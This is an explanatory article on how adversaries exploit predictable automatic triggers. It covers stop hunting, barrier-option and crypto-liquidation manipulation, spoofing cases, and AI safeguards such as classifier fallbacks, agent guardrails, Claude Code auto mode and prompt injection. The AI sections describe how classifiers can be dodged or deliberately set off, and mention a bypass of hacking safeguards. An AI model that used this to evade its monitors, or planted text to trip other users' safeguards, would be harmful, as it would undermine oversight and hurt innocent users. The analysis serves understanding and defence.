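# How adversaries exploit predictable automatic triggers in markets, AI safeguards and agents

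## What an automatic trigger is and how it can be exploited

An automatic trigger is a rule that carries out a fixed response when a measured signal crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall far enough. Spam filters quarantine messages that score high enough, and AI companies use similar rules to refuse requests that look dangerous enough. These rules act without waiting for a person, so people use them where a human decision would come too late or get too little attention.

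Anyone who can predict when a trigger fires can exploit it, either by making it fire on purpose or by doing the thing it guards against while staying just short of the threshold. The best-documented cases come from financial markets, and designers of AI safeguards now face the same two problems. "Trigger" here does not mean the hidden phrase that an attacker trains into a model to make it misbehave later, which *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, classes as a form of poisoning.

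### Signal, threshold, response and cost

The US stock market has an automatic trigger with published thresholds, called a circuit breaker. Its signal is the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large companies, which the exchanges compare through the day with its previous day's close. The response is a halt in trading across the whole market, which lasts 15 minutes after a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. and the rest of the day after a fall of 20%. The New York Stock Exchange set out these thresholds in a proposal that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, published as *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). A 15-minute halt harms everyone who wanted to trade during it, including investors who needed cash and had nothing to do with the fall.

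An investor's stop-loss order has the same parts on a small scale. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that once a share reaches a price the investor has chosen, the order becomes a sale at the market price, and the investor bears the difference if that is below the chosen price.

The AI example involves a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text in reply to text. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model called Claude Fable 5, which it considered capable enough in computer hacking and biology to be dangerous if misused. Smaller AI systems called classifiers therefore examine each exchange for signs of a dangerous task. The classifier's assessment is the signal. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold so that it also catches some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this group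 of requests a "safety margin". The response is a fallback, in which a weaker model answers the request.

The safeguards also hinder users with innocent questions. At launch, Anthropic said they fired in under 5% of sessions, but people with biology questions were affected more because the company had blocked almost all biology. Even people who wanted help with a lab result got the weaker model. In August, the company retrained the classifier and changed which requests trigger it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

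Whether a trigger is worth setting off depends largely on who suffers the consequences. A user who types an alarming request into Fable 5 disrupts only their own session, but someone who gets alarming text into a document that another person's AI system will read shifts the disruption to that person.

### Monitors and guardrails on AI agents

An agent is a language model with tools attached. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that read web pages, files and messages, choose an action, carry it out and then choose the next one. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that an AI model reads in order to change what the model does. Developers respond with monitors, which are programs or models that watch an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions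 and raise an alarm, and with guardrails, which are checks that allow or block an input, an output or the next action.

Zhou and colleagues sort guardrails into three kinds. The simplest are fixed rules that check for keywords, tool names or permissions. They are fast and predictable, but they cannot account for context, and an attacker can often evade them by rephrasing a request. Several toolkits help developers write such rules. In one of them, AgentSpec, developers specify a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step, according to *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents execute.

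Scoring classifiers are the most literal example of a signal and a threshold. A model gives each item a harm score (the signal), and a rule compares the score with a set value (the threshold). *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, gives Llama Guard as an example of a dedicated screening model.

Reasoning guardrails are language models that read the user's task, the agent's history and the proposed action, write out an analysis, and then give a verdict. There may be no numerical score to inspect, so the threshold is implicit in the model's judgement, but some inputs still fall just on either side of it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning helped guardrails handle unfamiliar cases but slowed them down, and notes that existing reasoning guardrails do not consistently outperform guardrails that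 skip the reasoning.

Real products combine these kinds of trigger. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which software approves the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode allows harmless actions on a fixed list, such as file searches, and edits inside the user's own project. A fast classifier, instructed to err towards blocking, approves or flags every other action. A slower stage reasons about an action only if the classifier flags it.

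A guardrail can also crash or run out of time before it returns a verdict. A fail-open design then allows the action, while a fail-closed design blocks it. Claude Code has elements of both. According to Anthropic's documentation, it denies an action if the company's server gives no verdict. But if the classifier is unavailable to review a helper agent's finished work, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a note to verify the work first.

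### Why designers make triggers fast, fixed and public

On 16 March 2020 the S&P 500 crossed the 7% threshold at 9:30:01 a.m., one second after the market opened, which was too fast for a committee to meet. A check that runs before every action an AI agent takes also has to be quick, because the delays add up and would otherwise make the agent useless. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* reports that the Open Agent Passport, a system that compares each proposed action with written policies, adds a median delay of 53 milliseconds.

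People also become less attentive as they answer more permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's actions during a coding session. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers were in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers guarding real files would probably refuse more often. But they would have to refuse more than six times as often to match the classifier.

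Fixing the rule in advance makes it credible. Circuit breakers date from the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day and parts of the market stopped working without a planned halt. The official inquiry, the Brady Report, concluded that it was "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance". If officials could waive the halt under pressure, traders would have to guess whether it was coming, and some would sell early based on that guess. A shared rule also lets separate exchanges act together. In March 2020, they all stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on four days.

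Publishing the conditions for a trigger is partly a matter of fairness. Brokers could reasonably disagree about whether a share has "reached" a price when someone offers to trade at that price or only when a trade takes place. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, settles this in a rule explained in its *Regulatory Notice 16-19*. Under the rule, an actual trade triggers a stop order, and a broker who uses another event must give the order a different name and disclose the event beforehand.

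Anthropic ran into the same expectation with Fable 5. It launched the model with an invisible safeguard on requests about developing frontier language models, and researchers objected strongly. Within days the company reversed course and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a fuller statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the company explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust".

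A fixed rule can also be audited. After the March 2020 halts, a working group of exchanges and industry advisers could compare the index with the rule second by second and confirm that each halt began when it should have. The Open Agent Passport produces a cryptographically signed record of its decisions so that they can be audited too.

When a trigger has a published threshold and a fixed response, an adversary can work out beforehand what a push will require and what it will achieve. At machine speed, nobody checks whether the signal is genuine before the trigger responds. For instance, Claude Code's auto mode pauses and hands control back to the user after the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic publishes both numbers in its documentation, and users cannot change them.

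### Setting off and dodging

Setting off a trigger means deliberately making it fire when the event it guards against has not happened. Dodging a trigger means doing what it guards against while keeping the signal on the safe side of the threshold. Setting off produces a false positive, and dodging produces a false negative. Both look like ordinary mistakes, but an adversary picks the time and the victim.

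Computer security has long had names for the two outcomes. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls it an integrity violation when an attacker gains access to what the classifier protects, and an availability violation when legitimate users lose access to it. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) illustrates both with a spam filter. A spammer can write a message that gets past the filter, or can cause so many false positives that the filter is no use to its owners. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) adds that the response itself can do the damage, for example when a false alarm leads a security system to wipe important data.

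Whether either attack pays is a matter of simple accounting. Write *t* for the threshold and *s* for the signal's present value. Setting off pays when

gain from the response > cost of moving the signal from *s* to *t*.

For dodging, write *u* for the value the signal would reach if the adversary acted without restraint. Dodging pays when

gain from the act > cost of holding the signal back from *u* to below *t*.

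The adversary's losses include the expected penalty for getting caught, and when success is uncertain, the adversary has to discount the gain by the odds of success. Holding back often reduces the gain too, because a smaller theft or a slower attack earns less.

Designers can make an attack more expensive by choosing a signal that costs a lot to move. The working group on circuit breakers considered replacing the S&P 500 index with a single traded product, such as SPY, a large fund that tracks the index. Its industry members argued strongly against this, because a burst of orders can briefly distort the price of one product. On 21 December 2020, SPY jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second. An adversary would have to move the prices of hundreds of companies at once to move the index by the same amount.

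### The two error rates, with and without an adversary

Suppose a classifier gives harmless items an average score of 0 and harmful items an average score of 2. Scores in both groups follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger fires above a threshold of 1. The threshold is then one standard deviation from each average. In a normal distribution, 15.9% of values are more than one standard deviation above the average, and the same share are more than one standard deviation below it. So the classifier flags 15.9% of harmless items (the false-positive rate) and misses 15.9% of harmful ones (the false-negative rate).

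Suppose an adversary can shift any item's score by 1. Adding 1 to harmless items raises their average to 1, which is the threshold, so half of them set off the trigger. Subtracting 1 from harmful items lowers their average to 1 as well, so half of them avoid it. Raising the threshold is the obvious remedy for too many false alarms. At 1.5, only 31% of the shifted harmless items set off the trigger, but 69% of the shifted harmful items avoid it.

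| Threshold | False positives, no adversary | False negatives, no adversary | Setting off succeeds | Dodging succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

The last two columns add up to 100% in every row because shifting each group's scores by 1 toward the other gives manipulated harmless and harmful items the same distribution. The score then can't be used to tell them apart, and moving the threshold makes one attack more likely to succeed and the other less likely. To lower both success rates, the designer has to change something else. If harmful items scored 4 on average and the threshold were 2, the same adversary would succeed 15.9% of the time in either direction. If the adversary could shift the original classifier's scores by only 0.5, each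 attack would succeed 31% of the time.

Deployed systems show a similar trade-off even when nobody is attacking. In Anthropic's tests, the fast stage of Claude Code's auto mode blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the reasoning stage added, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage analyzes actions further and is also more lenient, so the difference doesn't come only from a looser threshold. The 17% is also based on just 52 dangerous actions, while the false-positive rate is based on 10,000 actions.

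With Fable 5, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's hacking safeguards in June 2026, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This makes the safeguards harder to evade, but probably also makes them easier to trigger for anyone who can get text into someone else's session.

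## Pushing a price into stop-loss orders, option barriers and forced liquidations

A stop-loss order has a weakness that a spam filter doesn't, because it can move the price that triggers it. When the price falls to the order's threshold, the order sells, and the sale pushes the price down towards the thresholds of other people's orders. Someone who starts the fall doesn't have to pay for all of it. Traders call this tactic "running the stops" or "stop hunting". It also works upwards, because a trader who has bet on a fall can place a stop-loss order that buys if the price rises.

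### How other people's stops pay for the attack

Suppose a market's price starts at 100, falls by 0.01 for each unit sold and rises by 0.01 for each unit bought. An attacker borrows 100 units and sells them, which takes the price down to 99, so the average sale is at 99.5. Other traders have stop-loss orders for 300 units, which start to trigger at 99. These sales take the price down to 96. The attacker then buys 100 units to return to the lender, which lifts the price to 97, so the average purchase is at 96.5. The attacker has made 3 per unit, or 300 in total.

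Without the stops, the attacker would have sold at an average of 99.5 while the price went from 100 to 99, and bought at an average of 99.5 while it went back up. The gain would have been zero, and negative after fees. In general, if each unit traded moves the price by *k*, the attacker sells *q* units before the stops fire, and the stops sell *S* units, then

gain = *k* × *q* × *S*.

The attacker's own effect on the price cancels out, and what remains is the part of the fall that other people supplied.

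The attack works best when stops are close together, but the 300 units of stops don't all have to sit at 99. Suppose 100 units have their threshold at 99, 100 at 98 and 100 at 97. The first batch takes the price to 98, which triggers the second batch, which takes it to 97 and triggers the third. If the second batch sat at 97.5 instead, the fall would end at 98 and the attacker would gain only 100.

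It also depends on what other traders do before the attacker has bought back. If they decide the asset is cheap at 96 and bid it up, the gain shrinks and can become a loss:

| What happens after the attacker sells | Price when the attacker starts buying back | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No stops fire | 99 | 0 |
| Stops for 100 units fire | 98 | 100 |
| Stops for 300 units fire | 96 | 300 |
| Stops for 300 units fire, then the price recovers to 98.5 | 98.5 | 50 |
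| Stops for 300 units fire, then the price recovers to 99.5 | 99.5 | −50 |

The attacker breaks even at 99, where the attacker's own selling left the price. The owners of the stops sold 300 units at an average of 97.5. If the asset is still worth 100, they have lost 750, of which the attacker collects 300. The other 450 goes to other traders in the market, who on balance bought cheaply without planning to.

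Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen developed a more general version in *Predatory Trading* (Journal of Finance, 2005), a theoretical paper. In their model, one large trader has to sell, and others who know this sell at the same time and buy back later. They profit if they can sell before the forced selling has pushed the price down and buy back while it is still depressed. This requires a market that cannot absorb the forced sale at an unchanged price. The price then overshoots, falling below the level where it eventually settles (in the example above, it touches 96 and settles at 97). The paper also shows that a trader can profit from causing the crisis, if the victim has so little spare capital that a modest fall forces a sale.

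### Finding the stops

Banks don't publish their customers' stop-loss orders, but it isn't very hard for an outsider to guess where they are. *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (Osler, 2002) uses the complete order book of the Royal Bank of Scotland, a large currency dealer, from August 1999 to April 2000. The book held 9,655 orders worth over $55 billion in three currency pairs. A little under half were stop-loss orders. The rest were take-profit orders, which sell after a rise or buy after a fall and so push against the price move that triggers them.

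Almost 10% of the orders were placed at rates ending in 00, such as 123.00 yen to the dollar, compared with the 1% expected if orders were spread evenly. Among the orders the bank executed, take-profit orders clustered exactly at these round numbers, stop-loss orders to buy just above them, and stop-loss orders to sell just below. For example, 14.3% of the executed stop-loss orders to buy had thresholds in the ten steps above a 00 rate, against 6.9% in the ten steps below it. A rising rate therefore tends to trigger take-profit orders to sell when it reaches a round number and, if it keeps rising, a cluster of stop-loss orders to buy.

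Osler then looked for traces of this in prices, using minute-by-minute quotes for the dollar against the German mark, the yen and the pound from January 1996 to April 1998. The comparison was between round numbers (rates ending in 00 or 50) and 10,000 sets of arbitrary rates. There were three main results:

- Rates moved unusually fast after crossing a round number. The dollar-mark rate moved 0.061% on average in the next 15 minutes, against 0.054% after crossing an arbitrary number. Round numbers came out ahead in 51 of 58 ten-day periods.
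- The response to stop-loss orders was larger than the response to take-profit orders. Osler compared the extra movement after a rate crossed a round number, where stops dominate, with the extra movement after it turned back at one, where take-profits dominate.
- The response to stops also lasted longer. It remained statistically detectable for at least two hours, while the tendency to turn back at round numbers faded in under half an hour.

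A stop-loss order can trigger further stops, while a take-profit order pushes the price back the way it came. If stops sometimes trigger one another in waves, one would expect their effects on the price to be larger and last longer than those of take-profit orders.

The average difference is only 0.007 percentage points, or $7,000 on a $100 million position. But traders told Osler that large cascades happened about once a week at most, while rates crossed round numbers about five times a day, so most of the crossings in the average probably involved no cascade. The order book also covers a later period than the prices, so the argument assumes that customers were already placing their stops in the same way a few years earlier. This seems reasonable, since the habit comes from a liking for round numbers. The largest stops were even more concentrated than the rest. By value, 62% of stop-loss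 orders of $50 million or more were within about ten steps of a rate ending in 00, compared with 28% of take-profit orders that size.

None of this shows that anyone was hunting stops. Osler wrote that the statistics did not show even whether the orders caused the price movements, though Osler examined two other possible causes, central bank intervention and chaotic price processes, and found both unlikely. The paper mentions deliberate stop-running only as "market lore". The quotes do not identify traders, and a rate that somebody pushed past a round number looks the same in them as one that drifted past it by accident.

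### The banks that could read the order book

The customer's bank knows the order's threshold, size and direction because the customer had to tell it. It is also the other party to the trade, which gives it a simpler way to profit than the attacker in the worked example had.

Suppose a customer has left a stop-loss order to buy £10 million if the pound reaches $1.6050. The bank buys £10 million at an average of $1.6040, which helps push the rate to $1.6050. That triggers the order, and the bank sells the pounds to the customer at about that rate, gaining about $10,000. An outside attacker would have to sell the pounds in the market and hope the price hadn't already fallen back, but the bank can sell them directly to the customer whose order it triggered.

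In November 2014 the UK markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan, the Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS a total of £1.115 billion. It found that between January 2008 and October 2013 their currency traders had shared confidential information about customers' orders and had tried to manipulate rates, sometimes together with traders at other banks. Their main aims were to set off customers' stop-loss orders and to move the "fix", a daily benchmark exchange rate.

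The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) to the Royal Bank of Scotland, whose order book Osler had studied, describes traders telling their counterparts at other firms the size, direction and level of customers' stop-loss orders, then trading to move the rate to that level. One trader asked someone at another firm to trigger a customer's order, writing "HIT IT … I'm out of bullets haha". A trader quoted in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) to UBS wrote "i had stops for years but they got sick of my butchering", which suggests that at least some customers noticed. In the FCA's *Final Notice* to HSBC, one trader called customers' stops "free money", but trying to trigger them apparently carried a risk of loss, since another trader about to do so expected "massive glory or tears".

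These messages show intent, which Osler's price data could not, but they are much weaker evidence of scale. The notices describe several attempts to manipulate the fix in full, including the timing to the minute and the profit ($162,000 for HSBC in one case, $615,000 for the Royal Bank of Scotland in another). For stop-loss orders, they give only the method and the chat messages, not how many attempts succeeded or how much customers lost. The fines don't measure the damage from stop hunting either, because they were for poor control of the whole currency trading business.

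An honest bank will also buy pounds as the rate approaches a customer's threshold, because it will soon have to deliver them. The FCA accepts this, and that the bank may make money on it. An outside observer may be unable to distinguish this hedging from an attempt to trigger the customer's order, because both can involve the same purchases at the same times.

### Neil Phillips and the 12.50 barrier

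The best-documented case of someone setting off a financial trigger is *United States v. Phillips*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided in 2025. Neil Phillips, a British citizen, helped run Glen Point Capital, a London hedge fund. In October 2017, a dollar cost about 14 South African rand. Phillips expected Cyril Ramaphosa to win the leadership of South Africa's ruling party in December, and the rand to rise if he did. Glen Point paid about $2 million for a "one-touch barrier option", which would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 rand at any moment up to 2 January 2018.

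Ramaphosa won on 18 December, and the dollar fell to 12.52 rand, just above the 12.50 barrier, before climbing back to around 12.80. Two days later, Phillips told an employee to "lash it through" the barrier that night if the rate fell to 12.55, but it didn't fall that far.

On 26 December, at about two in the morning in South Africa, Phillips tried again. It was still Christmas Day in the United States, the American and European markets were closed, and few other traders were around to absorb a large order. Phillips told a banker in Singapore that the aim was to "trade thru" 12.50 and to accept whatever prices were on offer. The first $25 million moved the rate from around 12.58 to 12.5675. Another $50 million and then $200 million weren't enough, so Phillips had the banker keep selling in batches of $100 million. The rate touched 12.499 after a little under an hour, when the banker had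 sold $725 million. Phillips immediately told the banker to stop and asked for proof of the price.

The first $25 million had moved the rate by about 0.0125. At that pace, reaching the barrier should have taken roughly $160 million in total, but it took $725 million. Much of the difference was probably due to Morgan Stanley, which would have to pay out on the option and was selling rand during the same hour to hedge. It sold over $560 million worth, according to Moonstone's *SA-born trader gets probation and $1m fine for manipulating exchange rate*. Subtracting that from the total leaves about $165 million, close to the estimate. The match is partly luck, since markets don't respond so evenly, but it suggests that Morgan Stanley's hedging made the attack several times larger than it would otherwise have been.

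Triggering the option was still profitable. Once the selling stopped, the rate went back to 12.545. If Glen Point had sold its dollars at only 12.499 rand each and bought them all back at 12.545, it would have lost about $2.7 million. Buying back so many dollars would have pushed the rate up and increased the loss, perhaps by several million more, but the option paid $20 million. Phillips waited instead, and on 28 December the dollar was down to 12.2678 rand and the position was in profit. Glen Point also held a second one-touch option, with a barrier at 12.25, and sold another $35 million to trigger that too.

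The fall to 12.2678 makes the gain harder to measure, because the first option would probably have paid out two days later anyway. That isn't certain, since the fund's purchase of 9 billion rand may have contributed to the fall. Moonstone also reports that Morgan Stanley had offered to buy the option back for $13 million on 18 December. Compared with that offer, forcing the payout was worth $7 million. By 26 December the rate was further from the barrier and less time remained, so the option was probably worth less than $13 million and forcing the payout worth more than $7 million. Phillips was in effect paying to remove the risk that the rate would stay above 12.50 for another week.

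At trial, the defence was that Phillips had been "replacing delta". Delta is how much an option's value changes when the underlying price changes. Before the barrier breaks, a one-touch option gains value as the rand strengthens. Afterwards it is worth a fixed $20 million, and its owner no longer benefits from any further rise. A fund that still expects the rand to strengthen might therefore buy a lot of it at that moment. This is a real strategy, and it would explain large purchases near the barrier. It fits less well with buying in the middle of the night, at whatever price was available, and stopping the second the barrier broke. A prosecution expert testified that the trades were inconsistent with replacing delta, and the jury saw the chats. Phillips also argued that "barrier chasing" was a common practice that Morgan Stanley had expected.

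The jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud in 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *Glen Point’s Neil Phillips Loses Bid to Undo Fraud Conviction*, 2025) and acquitted him on a conspiracy charge. The judge sentenced him to time served, two years of supervised release and a $1 million fine. This was far below the six and a half to eight years in prison indicated by the sentencing guidelines, partly because Phillips had spent a month in a harsh Spanish prison after his arrest, and partly because the calculated loss of $18 million overstated how serious the offence was.

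Phillips appealed and lost on 3 September 2025. In spoofing, a trader places orders he means to cancel, so the orders themselves are a kind of false statement. Phillips's orders were real, and other traders could see the prices and take the other side. According to the court, his orders were fraudulent because he intended to send a false price signal to deceive whoever had to pay out on the option. The jury had to ask whether he would have made the same trades, at the same time and in the same amounts, without that intent. Prosecutors did not have to show that the resulting exchange rate was artificial. It also did not matter that the deceived party was a large bank with its own trading desk, since employees of Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan testified that their firms might not have paid if they had known why the barrier broke.

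Phillips then asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. Fisher, Hecker and colleagues argued for him in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that Congress had exempted ordinary currency trades from the law in question, and that a Briton in South Africa trading through Singapore could not have known that an American bank stood behind the option. The Court declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026. Lambert (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal* that it gave no reasons. A refusal to hear a case leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it, so the argument about exempt trades could be raised again in another court.

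The conviction depended on unusually good evidence. Phillips traded when hardly anyone else did, and put the purpose of the trades in writing. Lambert, who writes about currency markets, thinks the trades might ordinarily have gone unnoticed among the many others on a busy day.

### Lending and liquidation rules in crypto markets

Morgan Stanley could at least have refused to pay and let a court decide. Some crypto exchanges run as programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and pay out automatically once the program's conditions hold. They lend against a customer's deposit, and they take over or sell the customer's position when the deposit no longer covers the risk. Both the lending and the liquidation depend on a price that the program gets from an outside feed called an oracle. If a token is thinly traded, a few million dollars can move that price a long way.

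Mango Markets was an exchange of this type with its own token, MNGO. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts there and used one to sell the other a large amount of MNGO futures, which gain value when the token rises. Eisenberg then bought MNGO itself on the exchanges that fed Mango's oracle, and its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. The account that had bought the futures now showed an enormous profit, and Eisenberg could abandon the other, which showed an equal loss. Mango's lending rule counted the profit as collateral and let Eisenberg borrow about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies, most of what other customers had deposited. When the price of MNGO fell back, the collateral was nearly worthless. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under a deal with the token's holders, and publicly called the episode a legal and highly profitable trading strategy.

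In one respect, this favours the attacker more than stop hunting does. A stop hunter triggers forced sales and then has to profit from the price change that follows. Under Mango's rule, the attacker received the money directly as loans, so the high price had to last only until the loans went through.

A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three convictions. The two commodities counts failed because Eisenberg had been in Puerto Rico and prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district. That ruling did not address whether the trades were manipulative. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show a false statement to Mango Markets. The program checked only the collateral's value at the oracle's price, and it had no terms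 forbidding someone to move that price or requiring a borrower to repay. In Phillips's case, bank employees could testify that they would have wanted to know why the price had moved, but no one at Mango reviewed the loans before they went out. The two cases involved different statutes, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that removing human judgement from a payout can also remove the person whom the law would treat as deceived.

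On 26 March 2025, a trader targeted the liquidation rule at Hyperliquid, a large exchange for crypto futures. The trader took a short position worth about $4 million in JELLY, a small and thinly traded token, and positions in other accounts that would gain if the token rose. A short position loses money as the price rises. When the trader's collateral no longer covered the short, Hyperliquid's rules required a liquidation. The position was too large to close in the market, so it passed to a vault holding other customers' savings. Purchases on outside exchanges drove the token up more than fourfold, and at one point the vault was down about $12 million on paper. Because so little JELLY was traded, the vault couldn't close the position without pushing the price still higher.

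The people who operate Hyperliquid's blockchain then voted to remove JELLY from the exchange. They closed every position at $0.0095, roughly the price at which the trader had opened the short, although prices elsewhere were several times higher. This turned the vault's loss into a profit of about $700,000. Arkham, a firm that traces blockchain payments, calculated that the trader had put in about $7.2 million and withdrawn only about $6.3 million before Hyperliquid restricted the accounts. The trigger fired as planned, but the attack probably still lost money. Because the exchange had set aside the market price to rescue its vault, customers with honest bets on JELLY had to rely on it to compensate them, which it promised to do. Other traders now had to consider that a winning position on Hyperliquid might not pay out.

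A similar price spike occurred on Hyperliquid in August 2025, in futures on XPL, a token that had not yet started trading. The price roughly tripled within minutes, the exchange forcibly closed the positions of many traders who had bet against the token, and a few accounts with large bets on a rise made tens of millions of dollars. The exchange has to buy to close a short position, so each liquidation pushed the price up towards the level that triggered the next, as stop-loss orders do. It is unclear whether the buyers were trying to force the liquidations or were just buying heavily in a thin market. The public ledger shows only which accounts bought and when, and there are no chat messages like Phillips's to show their intent.

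## False signals to trading algorithms, and circuit breakers

Phillips had to sell $725 million to push a price through a threshold. Falsifying some other signal that a trading program relies on is usually cheaper. One such signal is the order book, an exchange's live list of offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks) that nobody has accepted yet. When bids far outnumber asks, the price often rises soon afterwards, so some programs treat this as a reason to buy. A trader can exploit these programs by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. In layering, a common form of spoofing, the trader places several such orders at different prices.

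### Tilting the order book

A simple measure of how far the book leans towards buyers is

imbalance = (bids − asks) / (bids + asks).

Order-book imbalance runs from −1, when there are only sell orders, to 1, when there are only buy orders. With 100 shares on each side, it is 0. If a spoofer adds false bids for 400 shares, it rises to (500 − 100) / (500 + 100), or 0.67, and a program set to buy above 0.5 starts buying.

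Suppose the highest bid is 10.00, the lowest ask is 10.02, and the spoofer has 50 shares for sale at 10.02. The false bids sit a little below 10.00, behind the real ones, so they probably won't trade. The program buys the spoofer's 50 shares at 10.02. The spoofer then cancels the false bids and places false asks for 400 shares, which take the imbalance to −0.67. A program that sells when the imbalance is below −0.5 sells 50 shares to the spoofer at 10.00. The spoofer has the same number of shares as before and has made 1.00. If the false orders also move the price, the gain is larger.

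With *N* real shares on each side and a program that buys when the imbalance exceeds *h*, the spoofer needs false bids for more than 2*Nh* / (1 − *h*) shares. That is 200 shares in the example, 800 if the program waits for an imbalance of 0.8, and 20,000 with the original threshold if the book holds 10,000 real shares on each side. Placing the orders costs almost nothing, but anyone can accept them until the spoofer cancels them. A large seller who does so leaves the spoofer with 400 unwanted shares.

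### Swift Trade

Swift Trade, a Toronto firm, layered orders on the London Stock Exchange throughout 2007. It operated through more than 3,000 traders in over 150 locations, according to the *Decision Notice* (2011) from the FSA, the UK regulator that preceded the FCA. The traders placed large orders near the best price, filled a small order on the other side once the price had moved, cancelled the large orders within seconds, and then repeated this in the opposite direction. Each price movement was small, but the FSA estimated the total profit at more than £1.75 million.

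The firm relied on a second automatic response to get its orders into the exchange's order book. It placed bets on share prices with two brokers, first Merrill Lynch and later Penson, whose computers immediately hedged each bet with a matching order for the shares. When Swift Trade cancelled a bet, the broker's computer cancelled the share order too. The exchange could see which broker placed an order, but not which client was behind it.

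Traders at other firms testified about the effects of the false orders in *7722656 Canada Inc and The Financial Services Authority* (2012), Swift Trade's challenge to its fine in the Upper Tribunal. Christopher Townsend, who ran program trading at the bank UBS, said the orders typically stood five to seven price steps from the best price. No single order looked too large, and the pattern became visible only over time, as prices rose and fell in a sawtooth. UBS scaled back or switched off some of its programs in response. Another firm, GSA Capital, thought it might have lost up to $30,000 a day, but the tribunal had no clear evidence of anyone's losses.

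Swift Trade argued that its competitors' algorithms reacted in predetermined ways and that its own traders were just cleverer. The tribunal rejected this because Swift Trade never meant its large orders to trade. A one-penny fall on a typical order for 20,000 shares would have lost £200, more than the £100 to £150 or so that the firm let a trader lose in a day. When the firm considered software that would have restricted cancellations, one manager objected that the strategy would be "losing ten to win one" if traders couldn't cancel.

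In June 2007 Merrill Lynch imposed a minimum lifetime for orders and a cap on how many a trader could have open. The exchange later ran a detection program over its records and found 25,917 suspicious patterns in orders sent through Merrill Lynch from January to May, but only 128 from June to August. The restrictions probably account for much of the drop, but not all of it, because Merrill Lynch also suspended Swift Trade's access twice and the traders changed their methods to avoid detection. For example, one Swift Trade manager suggested that a trader post 60,000 shares at a time instead of 150,000. Swift Trade then moved to Penson without mentioning the restrictions, and the program found 31,834 suspicious patterns there in about three months.

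The tribunal upheld the £8 million fine and said it might well have set a higher one. The Court of Appeal also ruled against Swift Trade, and the FCA imposed the fine in January 2014, more than three years after the company was dissolved.

### JPMorgan, and enforcement since 2025

In September 2020 the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million in the largest US spoofing settlement. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, found that the bank's traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious metals and US government bond futures between 2008 and 2016. The heads of both trading desks had taken part, and the bank had failed to stop the spoofing despite alerts from its own surveillance system. According to the CFTC (2020), the payment consisted of a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million in restitution for victims and $172.0 million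 in surrendered profits.

Recent US penalties have been far smaller, though they mostly concern individuals:

- Brett Falloon and the firm Flatiron Futures Traders agreed in September 2025 to pay $200,000, and Falloon accepted a 12-month trading ban. The regulator alleged that the contracts in Falloon's spoof orders outnumbered those in the genuine orders five to one, as Banares (2025), in *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME*, reported.
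- Gregg Smith, one of the JPMorgan traders, must pay $200,000 and stay out of these markets for three years under a court order that the CFTC (2026) announced in January.
- Sidney Lebental agreed in May 2026 to pay $200,000 and accepted a one-month ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026). The alleged spoofing took place on about 50 occasions in 2019, as Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026) notes, so the settlement came nearly seven years later.

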